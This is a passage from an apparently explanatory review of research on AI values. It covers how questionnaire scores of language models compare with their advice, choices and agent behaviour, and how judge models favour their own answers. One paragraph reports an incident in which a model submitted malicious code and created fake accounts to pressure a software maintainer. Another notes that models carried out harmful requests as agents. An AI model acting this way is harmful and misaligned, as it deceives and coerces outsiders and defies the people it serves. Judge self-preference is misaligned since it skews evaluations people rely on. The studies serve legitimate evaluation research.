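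The simplest remedy is to test the 549 links again on new people. If 46 new raters judged each reply, only about 5 of the 220 chance links would pass again in the same direction. About half of the genuine links near the threshold would also fail, so 85 raters would be better. A Bonferroni correction would need no new data, but with 46 raters it would require correlations of about 0.6 and leave few items.

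### What the scores of 44 models show

Han and colleagues tested 44 models in early 2025. Most scored highest on Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction, and lowest on Tradition, Power and Achievement. The scores below are differences from each model's own average rating:

| Model | Benevolence | Security | Self-Direction | Tradition | Power | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +0.79 | +0.32 | +0.62 | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
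| Claude 3 Opus | +0.71 | +0.79 | +0.45 | −0.22 | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.78 | +0.34 | +0.70 | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Mistral Small (September 2024) | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) | +0.92 | +0.59 | +0.60 | −0.74 | −0.20 | −0.52 |

Models that reason before answering scored higher on Benevolence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, rose from 0.65 to 0.95 with reasoning switched on. Smaller models mostly had flatter profiles, which may mean they barely distinguished between the replies.

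Chance items probably weaken this pattern more than they create it. A chance item is close to a randomly chosen reply, and a model rates random replies at its overall average, on average, so such items pull a score towards zero. The low Power scores are therefore fairly credible, but the high Self-Direction scores are less so, because with only 11 items a few unusual replies can change the result. The agreement between 44 models adds little support, since they all rated the same 11 replies.

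Han and colleagues also told GPT-4o to hold each of the ten values in turn and gave it that value's definition. This is a useful test of the items because the score for the target value should rise most. All ten target scores rose, but the target score rose most for only four values. When GPT-4o was told to value Benevolence, its score rose by 0.11 on Benevolence and 1.08 on Security. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of Benevolence. It is at least as plausible that the few Benevolence items measure the value poorly, or that GPT-4o's score was already too high to rise much.

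### GPT-4o in the role of different groups

In another experiment, Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a man, a woman, a left-wing person and so on. They compared the differences between these roles with those between 37,498 respondents to the European Social Survey, and report that GPT-4o exaggerates differences between groups. This holds for gender and for some political differences, but their results for age show the opposite:

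| Difference in score | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, men minus women | −0.11 | +0.58 |
| Conformity, men minus women | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.03 | +0.74 |
| Tradition, left minus right | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| Stimulation, ages 20–39 minus 80 and over | +0.83 | +0.11 |
| Conformity, ages 20–39 minus 80 and over | −0.77 | −0.02 |

The survey scores come from the PVQ and GPT-4o's scores come from Value Portrait, so a gap of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both columns. The reversed signs are therefore stronger evidence of error than the sizes of the gaps. Among people, women score slightly higher than men on Tradition, but GPT-4o scored higher when playing a man than when playing a woman. Anyone who uses GPT-4o to simulate survey respondents should expect errors of this kind. The errors are in how GPT-4o imitates people, so they aren't evidence of its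 own values.

### What human ratings leave unsettled

Human raters decided which value each reply stands for, but all the replies came from GPT-4o. If people with a strong sense of tradition would give the lonely person advice that GPT-4o didn't generate, the benchmark can't include it. GPT-4o and related models may also rate the replies higher because the replies resemble their own writing. Subtracting the average rating removes a general preference for the replies, but not a preference for some of them over others.

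The raters were also all English speakers, and 60% of them were white. Han and colleagues argue that this matters less than in an opinion survey, because they use the raters only to link replies to the PVQ. But testing whether the links hold elsewhere (measurement invariance) would require raters from other countries.

A more basic limitation is that the models still rate themselves. A model's rating of the reply about loneliness may not match what it would write to a lonely user, so Song and colleagues replace the rating with the probability that the model would write each reply.

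## Checking stated values against what the model does

A developer who reads that a model scores high on Security will probably expect it to give the insurance clerk cautious advice. To test whether questionnaire scores support such predictions, researchers choose a behaviour that should depend on the value, measure it without naming the value, and correlate the results with the scores.

Researchers need evidence, ideally from people, that the chosen behaviour reflects the value. If nobody has shown that advising the clerk to stay is associated with valuing security, a low correlation could result from a flaw in either measure. The wording of the prompt also matters, because asking the model to weigh security against independence reveals the purpose of the test and turns it into a second questionnaire.

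The correlation can be calculated across values, to show whether one model ranks its values in the same order in both measures, or across models, to show whether those that score highest on a value also act on it most. Suppose three models score +0.8, +0.5 and +0.2 on Security and advise the clerk to stay in 40%, 55% and 70% of their replies. All three might rank Security above Stimulation in both measures, but the higher a model scores on Security in the questionnaire, the less often it advises the clerk to stay. Anyone choosing between models needs the correlation across models, but many studies report only the correlation across values.

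### Scoring a model by the replies it would write

Song and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with the probability that a model would write each of the replies in Value Portrait, which people's own PVQ scores had linked to values. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens (words or parts of words) gives the probability of the whole reply, P, and its logarithm is easier to handle because it turns the product into a sum. The score for a value is:

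score = average over questions of (average of ln P(reply given the question) over the replies linked to that value)

Suppose two questions have replies linked to Security. The first has one such reply, with a log-probability of −60, and the second has two, with −80 and −100. The questions average −60 and −90, so the model's score for Security is −75. Averaging within each question first stops a question with several linked replies from counting more. If the same model scores −82 for Stimulation, the method ranks Security higher.

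Commercial developers often don't disclose these probabilities, so Song and colleagues used eight open models. They gave each model the 40-item and 21-item PVQ and compared the resulting rankings of the ten values with the ranking from the replies:

| Model | Agreement between the two questionnaires | Agreement between the 40-item PVQ and the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .94 | .26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | .10 |
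| GPT-OSS 120B | .81 | .27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .42 | .26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .46 | .45 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .67 | .52 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .85 | −.08 |
| Average | .74 | .31 |

These are rank correlations. With ten values, .74 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about two places, and .31 means they differ by more than three. In random rankings, they would differ by about four. The 21-item PVQ agreed slightly less with the replies (.28), and two personality questionnaires showed a similar gap.

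The .74 benchmark is generous, because the short PVQ is a cut-down version of the long one. But in all eight models, the two questionnaires agreed with each other more than either agreed with the replies, though the difference was negligible for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Song and colleagues tested whether the PVQ and the replies might measure different things, in people as well as in models, using the 681 people who had rated the replies. They divided these people into five groups, used four to estimate which replies go with which values, and checked the result on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. People in the test groups gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own PVQ profiles (p = .001), so for people, the PVQ predicts something about which replies they identify with.

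### Noise or a different set of values

The low agreement could mean that a model's replies express a different set of values from its questionnaire answers. It could also mean that the reply scores are mostly noise. Song and colleagues' own results give some reason to suspect noise. They calculated how much of the variation between items the value labels explain:

| Scores | Explained by the value labels | Expected by chance |
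|---|---|---|
| Models' answers to the 40-item PVQ | 52.6% | 23.1% |
| Models' probabilities for the replies | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| People's average ratings of the same replies | 8.4% | 2.3% |

In the models, two replies linked to Security had no more in common than two replies picked at random. An average over such replies says little about Security. If two measures reflect exactly the same values, noise still limits how well they can correlate:

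highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the questionnaire's reliability is .74, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to .31 if the reliability of the reply scores were about .13. That would be very low, but it is conceivable given the table. Scoring each model on two random halves of the replies would help show whether the reliability is that low.

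Either way, the questionnaire profile doesn't predict these probabilities. This result doesn't show that the ranking from the replies is the model's true ranking.

### Items that give away what they test

Song and colleagues think that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what the items are about. They showed seven of the models each item with a definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. The models' average F1 score, which is 1 when every answer is right, was .69 for the 40-item PVQ and .09 for Value Portrait.

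The low figure for Value Portrait shows that the models couldn't guess the labels, which is enough for the argument about consistency, but it is weak evidence of how well they understood the replies. Some of the labels are far from obvious, such as Achievement for advice to a lonely person to contact family and friends, so human readers might fail this test too.

Song and colleagues tested this more directly by rewriting the questionnaires to replace obvious wording with concrete behaviour. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the longer personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the trait labels explained fell in all eight models, from 49% to 24% overall. On the PVQ it fell in only five of the eight, and from 53% to 43% overall. Obvious wording therefore explains much of the consistency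 for personality and perhaps some of it for values. The rewritten PVQ items were still fairly easy to identify, so the experiment may understate the effect.

Instruction training seems to strengthen this effect. Across four pairs of models, each with a version before and after this training, the value in question accounted for 42% of the variation in answers to the original PVQ before training and 61% after. The rewritten items showed no such increase. Training also raised scores for socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in only 7 of 12 on the replies. A developer who checked the training with a questionnaire would therefore have seen a more consistent improvement than the replies showed.

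Role-play produced another mismatch. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a man, a woman, a young person and so on, and compared the shifts in the models' scores with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. The match in direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, averaged .60 for the 40-item PVQ and −.03 for the replies.

The average for the replies obscures a split between groups. The match was −.59 for men and +.62 for women, and −.69 for right-wing and +.65 for left-wing people. Song and colleagues call this incoherent, but a simple explanation is possible. The role prompts may have changed how the models write in general, largely regardless of the role. The human differences for men and women point in opposite directions, so if every role prompt moved the reply scores the same way, one match would be positive and the other negative, much as they were.

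### Whether the probability of a reply is behaviour

Log-probabilities can arguably be treated as behaviour, even though users never see them, because the model draws its replies from these probabilities. The method also doesn't rely on self-report or on a judge model that might mislabel the text. However, it scores particular wordings rather than the advice users care about.

Suppose a model advises the clerk to be cautious 90% of the time, spread evenly over a million possible wordings, and to resign at once 10% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand. Each cautious wording has a probability of 0.9 in a million, and each reckless one has a probability of 100 in a million. Comparing the probabilities of one reply of each kind would suggest that the model prefers reckless advice.

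Reply length causes a similar problem. If every token has a probability of one half, a reply of 40 tokens has a log-probability of about −28, and one of 60 tokens has about −42. A value with long replies would therefore score low. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token, and the gap between questionnaires and replies remained, although some correlations changed in size.

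The researchers also checked whether the models might plausibly write such replies. Each model wrote ten replies to every question, and the researchers ranked these together with the five ready-made ones by probability. The most probable ready-made reply typically ranked fourth out of 15. This suggests that the models might plausibly write that reply, but it is weaker evidence about the other four. If the ranking used total probability, short replies would also have had an advantage.

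Song and colleagues place their measure between a questionnaire and free writing, which seems right. It is better evidence of conduct than a self-rating, but a researcher who wants to know what advice the clerk would get should also collect that advice and have people read it. Contreras did this for other traits and found an even weaker relation with self-reports.

### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

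Free writing is part of the test in Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each with a task that people might really set a chatbot:

| Questionnaire | Task | What counts as showing the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Stereotyped words that differ by gender |
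| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Better-off areas for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on everyday dilemmas | Advice that affirms the moral value at stake |

The housing prompts differed only in the user's race, and the models chose from a fixed list of 20 neighbourhoods in each city. The morality task covered care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity, and GPT-4o decided whether the advice affirmed the relevant value.

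When Jung and colleagues ranked the models by questionnaire and by task, the correlations between the two rankings were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that gave the least prejudiced answers tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity, which research on hiring links to worse prospects. The questionnaires did correlate with one another much as they do in people, and models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (.47). A researcher who looked only at those correlations might have called the tests valid.

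The study compares models with one another, as a buyer needs to, but it includes only 16 because another couldn't follow the task instructions. With 16 independent models, a correlation has to reach about .5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and these models aren't fully independent because several belong to the same families. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong positive relation than for a negative one.

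The tasks may also measure something other than prejudice. In the housing task, larger models within a family tended to show more bias while scoring lower on the racism questionnaire. They may be better at recognising racist statements and also know more about where racial groups live, which would let them match users to neighbourhoods by race. That advice would still be discriminatory, but it need not come from anything like the resentment the questionnaire was designed to detect. Another possible cause, which Jung and colleagues suggest, is that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a trained refusal to endorse it, while a request for a reference letter does not.

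### Choosing an action from a list

Collecting and judging free text is slow, so other researchers have the model choose between described actions. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, combined 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health. For each of the 132 combinations and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, they had a model write one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They then asked seven models whether they agreed with each value and, separately, had them choose between the two actions.

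In one case, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power in the context of health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it. Shen and colleagues report substantial misalignment of this kind, with average alignment rates from .18 for GPT-3.5 to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. The rates are F1 scores, calculated as:

F1 = 2 × rejected in both tasks ÷ (2 × rejected in both tasks + mismatches)

Between 70% and 80% of the answers were endorsements, and Shen and colleagues chose to score the rarer answer, rejection. Their F1 formula therefore leaves out values that a model endorsed in both tasks. If a model endorses 80 of 100 values both times, rejects 5 both times and is inconsistent on 15, its answers match on 85% of the values, but its F1 is only .40. The models' raw match rates ranged from 81% for GPT-3.5 to 86% for GPT-4o.

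The direction of the mismatches is more informative. GPT-3.5 nearly always rejected a value in words and then chose the action that expressed it (1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches). Claude Sonnet 4 mostly endorsed a value and then chose the action that went against it (903 of 1,106). In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them. Many people would see no contradiction there, and the "action" is a sentence in the first person. The test is useful for comparing a model's view of a value in the abstract with its view of a concrete case, but it doesn't record how the model behaves.

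In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 real Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions for all ten Schwartz values, and the researchers arranged these into five questions with four options each. In one post, a separated parent complains that the father plans to introduce their three-year-old son to a new partner without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting and focusing on the boy's enjoyment. Ten models and 47 Americans answered the questions and the 40-item PVQ, with each American seeing about 110 of the questions.

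Across the ten values, PVQ scores correlated with choices at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. The choices of any two models correlated at .99 or more, and the models' average choices correlated at .99 with people's. But correlations between the choices of any two people ranged from −.79 to .98.

Huang, Qin and colleagues interpret this as a shared set of values in current models, but the quality of the options could also explain the agreement. If proposing a meeting is better advice than insisting on one's rights, most respondents will choose it, whatever they value. The option for Power may often be the worst of the four because the writer had to fit power into a situation that didn't call for it. Models and the average person would then agree because both recognise good advice. This would partly explain the weak link with the PVQ, since an option's popularity would depend on more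 than the value behind it. Questions whose options people rate as equally sensible would help separate the two explanations.

A second experiment asked four models either to pick the option that best reflected a given value or to answer as a person who strongly holds it. With the first instruction, the models picked the intended option 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy was lower with the second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, at 3.9 points. Huang, Qin and colleagues call this "role-play resistance", but a realistic portrayal would produce a small drop, because someone who strongly values achievement might still choose the kinder option in a family quarrel.

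### Reasoning before giving advice

If models depart from their stated values because they answer too quickly, reasoning first should help. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, a follow-up that shares an author with Shen and colleagues' study, tests this with 4,941 requests for advice, reworded to leave out explicit mentions of values. The alignment rate is again an F1 score, this time averaged over values that the model wanted to encourage, leave neutral or discourage. On a common set of 500 requests, the results were:

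| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .453 | .415 | .303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .477 | .498 | .307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .477 | .432 | .284 |
| Qwen3 8B | .442 | .399 | .302 |

Reasoning lowered alignment in three of the four models and raised it slightly in Gemini. In GPT-4o, Stimulation, Power and Achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while Security and Universalism more often carried over.

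The paper calls this "pseudo-deliberation", the appearance of principled reasoning without the matching conduct. The label is too strong for some of the cases it covers. An adviser who considers the clerk's ambition and decides that the savings matter more has deliberated properly, even if the final advice never mentions ambition.

The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. Two OpenAI models decided which values each text expressed, and their agreement with human annotators on 240 examples was moderate, with a kappa of .62. Two humans agreed more closely, with kappas of .75 and .81 on the two parts of the task. If the judges miss values more often in text that models write after reasoning, measured alignment would fall even if the advice stayed the same.

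The same judge is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy, in which a second system compares the values found in the final reply with the stated ones and rewrites the reply to reduce the difference. This improved alignment more than correcting the reasoning did. But the same judge both finds the values for the system and measures the improvement, so some of the gain may come from writing to suit that judge. Human readers would have to confirm that the rewritten advice expresses the intended values.

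### The comparable gap in people

People don't always act on their values either. Shen and colleagues took the term "value–action gap" from environmental and social psychology, where researchers have studied the gap in, for example, recycling among students in Hong Kong. The usual explanations include people's wish to look good in a questionnaire and the circumstances in which they act. For example, a student who cares about waste may not have time to find the right bin.

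This makes perfect agreement an unreasonable standard for models. But the similar correlations for people and models in *Knowing But Not Doing* are weak evidence that the gap is the same. With only ten values, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of .41 runs from about −.3 to .8, so the data can't distinguish people from models or either from zero. Comparing average profiles also doesn't show whether people who value security more than others choose it more often, which is what matters most in people.

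The evidence that questionnaire answers predict behavior is better for people than for models. Song and colleagues' held-out test found a link between people's questionnaire answers and the same replies on which the models' questionnaires did poorly. Jung and colleagues cite research in which people with more sexist scores rated female job applicants lower and recommended them less often for management. In both cases, the human questionnaire was only a modest predictor.

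The causes of inconsistency probably differ between people and models too. A model gives up no time, money or friendships when it picks an option from a list, so such sacrifices can't explain its inconsistency as they can a person's. It is more likely that the model recognises the questionnaire items or has been trained to give approved answers. Its answers may therefore be wrong by a different amount than a person's, or even in a different direction.

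### From answers to agents

The behaviour discussed so far has been text in a conversation. Companies also deploy models as agents, inside software (a scaffold) that supplies information, stores notes and turns the model's output into actions such as sending an email or running a program. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that we can learn little about such systems from questionnaire-style tests. They mean tests that describe a situation briefly and infer a broad tendency from the model's answer, which would include the choice tasks above.

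Their argument is that such a conclusion needs two assumptions. Scaffold-generalization means that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. Situation-generalization means that its behaviour carries over from the tested situations to the other relevant ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first and give four reasons to doubt it:

- An agent gets a stream of emails, files and messages in which the morally important fact may be buried, while a test item usually states it outright.
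- It builds its own actions out of many small steps, each of which may look harmless, and has no list of options to choose from.
- It acts repeatedly and adapts to the results, whereas most test items end after one answer.
- Its scaffold prompts it to plan and gives it a memory, which changes how it arrives at a decision.

Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns ability more than values. For instance, tools make a model better at answering questions about dates, but this doesn't show that they change what it favours. Other findings are more relevant to values. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, without any trick to get round their training. In another, standard training with human feedback corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and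 Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the assumption is still an open empirical question.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to outsiders' software and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting the code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

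The argument has limits. The clerk's request is an ordinary chat, so scaffold-generalization isn't needed there, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for specific risks in chat. A questionnaire could also give the wrong rate of harm for every agent and still rank the agents correctly. Studies like that of Jung and colleagues, run on agents instead of chatbots, could test whether it does.

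Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking a test first on models that developers have trained to have known tendencies. For the clerk's case, researchers could train one model to favour secure jobs and another to favour risky ones, confirm the difference in the advice they write, and then give both the PVQ in several settings. If both models got the same Security scores, the questionnaire would have failed the check, and researchers would know this before using it on a model whose leanings are unknown.

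## How far a judge model favours its own answers

The advice a model writes is better evidence of its values than its answers to a questionnaire. In large studies, a judge model usually evaluates that advice, and it may belong to the same family as the model that wrote it. Suppose four models advise the insurance clerk, and one of them ranks all four replies. If it puts its own reply first, that reply may be the best, or the judge may be showing self-preference, which means ranking its own reply higher than it deserves.

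### Deserved and undeserved preference

Telling the two apart takes a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as an answer key. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the arithmetic for a judge that repeatedly chooses between its own answer and another model's. It uses three quantities:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one.
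- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse.

A perfect judge would pick itself in exactly the share of comparisons it deserves to win, Acc. The bias is the actual share minus the deserved one, which works out as:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

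The term before the minus sign is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer although it is worse, and the term after it is the share in which the judge rejects its own answer although it is better. If Acc is 0.6, ILSP 0.4 and LSP 0.9, the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, but that answer is better in only 60%.

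A bias of zero doesn't mean that the judge is accurate. If its own answers are better 60% of the time, and it has an ILSP of 0.3 and an LSP of 0.8, the two parts of the bias cancel at 0.12 each, but the judge still gets 24% of the comparisons wrong. A positive bias doesn't always mean that the judge favours itself, either. A judge that picks at random has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5. If its own answers are better only 40% of the time, its bias is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, because most of its mistakes benefit its own weak answers. Much of the current dispute is about how to distinguish this kind of incompetence from favouritism.

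### Recognition or familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of why models prefer their own answers, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models on a small number of examples to recognise their own news summaries. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers took this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

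Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4 showed an especially strong preference for its own answers. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, and is low for text the model might easily have written itself. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whoever had written it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour answers from other models that write as it does, such as those in the same family.

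Summaries have no answer key, so models in such studies may sometimes have preferred their own because they were better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used maths problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with each pair presented in both orders. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of .80 for maths, .71 for knowledge and .90 for programming.

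Some of this correlation comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. They used pairs of answers in which only one was right and one was always the judge's own. If the judge's answer was right in 80% of the pairs, it could score 80% by always choosing its own answer.

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge in the study, preferred its own answer in 86% of maths pairs and 73% of knowledge pairs where that answer was wrong. Across all pairs, it chose its own answer only 55% of the time in maths and 52% in knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, but a model that has made a mistake might accept the same mistake from any other model.

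### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues tested this possibility directly. They took questions on which the judge had given the worse answer, and replaced that answer with another model's, which was also worse than the competing one. The judge no longer had an answer of its own to favour. They define self-preference as what remains after subtraction:

self-preference = (how often the judge picks its own inferior answer) − (how often it picks another model's inferior answer to the same question)

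They applied this to 37,448 comparisons, repeating the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. The results varied widely:

| Judge and task | Picks its own inferior answer | Picks another model's inferior answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
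| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Measured self-preference was on average 89.6% lower than with the older method, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's uncertainty about questions it can't answer.

The 89.6% matches the unweighted average reduction across 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' bad answers over its own. Capping these at 100% still gives an average of about 85%, so the finding doesn't depend on them. Individual judges can differ considerably from the average. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, kept more than a third of its measured self-preference in maths, although that figure is based on only 20 wrong answers.

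The subtraction may also have removed some effects that didn't come from uncertainty. A judge with high confidence in a false answer will choose it whoever wrote it, and the subtraction removes that effect too.

For tasks without an answer key, such as translation, Roytburg and colleagues had other models decide which answer was worse. They took this method from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard of quality. They recommend human labels for future work because model judges may have biases unrelated to who wrote an answer.

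### Checklists that a program can verify

Judging by a rubric of yes/no questions might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that both wrote and judged answers. For each judge they calculated:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it marks as passes)

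A judge that overlooks 15% of its own failures and 10% of those of unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5.

On IFEval, a set of instructions such as "no commas" that a program can check, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1. Most of these ratios were close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, and Pombal and colleagues count only two as significant. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that a program passes or fails, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5.

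A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it probably overlooked very few failures by unrelated models, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. GPT-5 also writes good programs, so its remaining failures may be unusually hard to spot. To account for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but 0 in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect but apparently not all of it.

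The next test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are matters of opinion that no program can check, so a majority vote of five judge models served as the reference. After correction for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100. GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6 points, which could decide the order of two leading models.

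The other judges mostly showed little self-preference. Across all 12, the average shift was only about 1.4 points, and five models marked themselves down slightly. Six other judges also gave Gemma 3 4B's answers between 3 and 5 points too much, so the 10.9 extra points it gave itself can't all be self-preference. The reference is also imperfect, because when GPT-5 disagrees with five other models about its own answer, GPT-5 may sometimes be right.

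Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy, and weaker for those about following instructions. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault. This is a concern for research on values, because a criterion such as "acknowledges the clerk's wish for independence" is more like a criterion about communication than one that requires counting commas.

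Pombal and colleagues also tested the older explanations, that judges favour answers they recognise as their own or find familiar. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This supports the recognition explanation, although a judge might also say it wrote an answer because the answer looks good. The familiarity explanation had less support, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, which should all be familiar.

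### Eight judges and the same medical answers

Another way to hold quality constant is to keep the answer and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer they calculated:

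rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote it)

If the others put an answer in fifth place on average and its author puts it second, the bias is 3. All eight judges had a positive bias, with an average of 1.22 places. The ranks below follow from the win rates and average ranks that Ansari and colleagues report:

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Rank bias | Extra rubric points for itself (scale 0–5) |
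|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The table also shows why counting wins is misleading as a measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B put its own answers ahead in only 18.8% of its own comparisons, yet it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

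The rank bias can't compare every judge fairly either. The other judges ranked Opus second on average, so its bias could hardly exceed 1. Its bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum, but it is little evidence of how far Opus would promote a mediocre answer. Rubric points have a different flaw, which is that they can reflect how strictly a judge marks in general. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them near the top, which suggests that it marks all answers strictly.

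The other seven judges are not neutral either. When a judge moves its own answer up a list of eight, it pushes other answers down. If every judge promotes its own answer by the same amount, about an eighth of the measured bias comes from the other judges pushing that answer down, and the average of 1.22 places corresponds to judges promoting their own answers by about 1.07 places.

The bias was smaller when the eight models held conversations with a simulated patient. It averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and the length of the conversation had no clear effect.

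It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers is undeserved. It may rank them first because they sound like its own, or because they have qualities that doctors would also value. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the ranks show that judges disagree about their own answers, but not which judges are right.

### Pairs of equal quality

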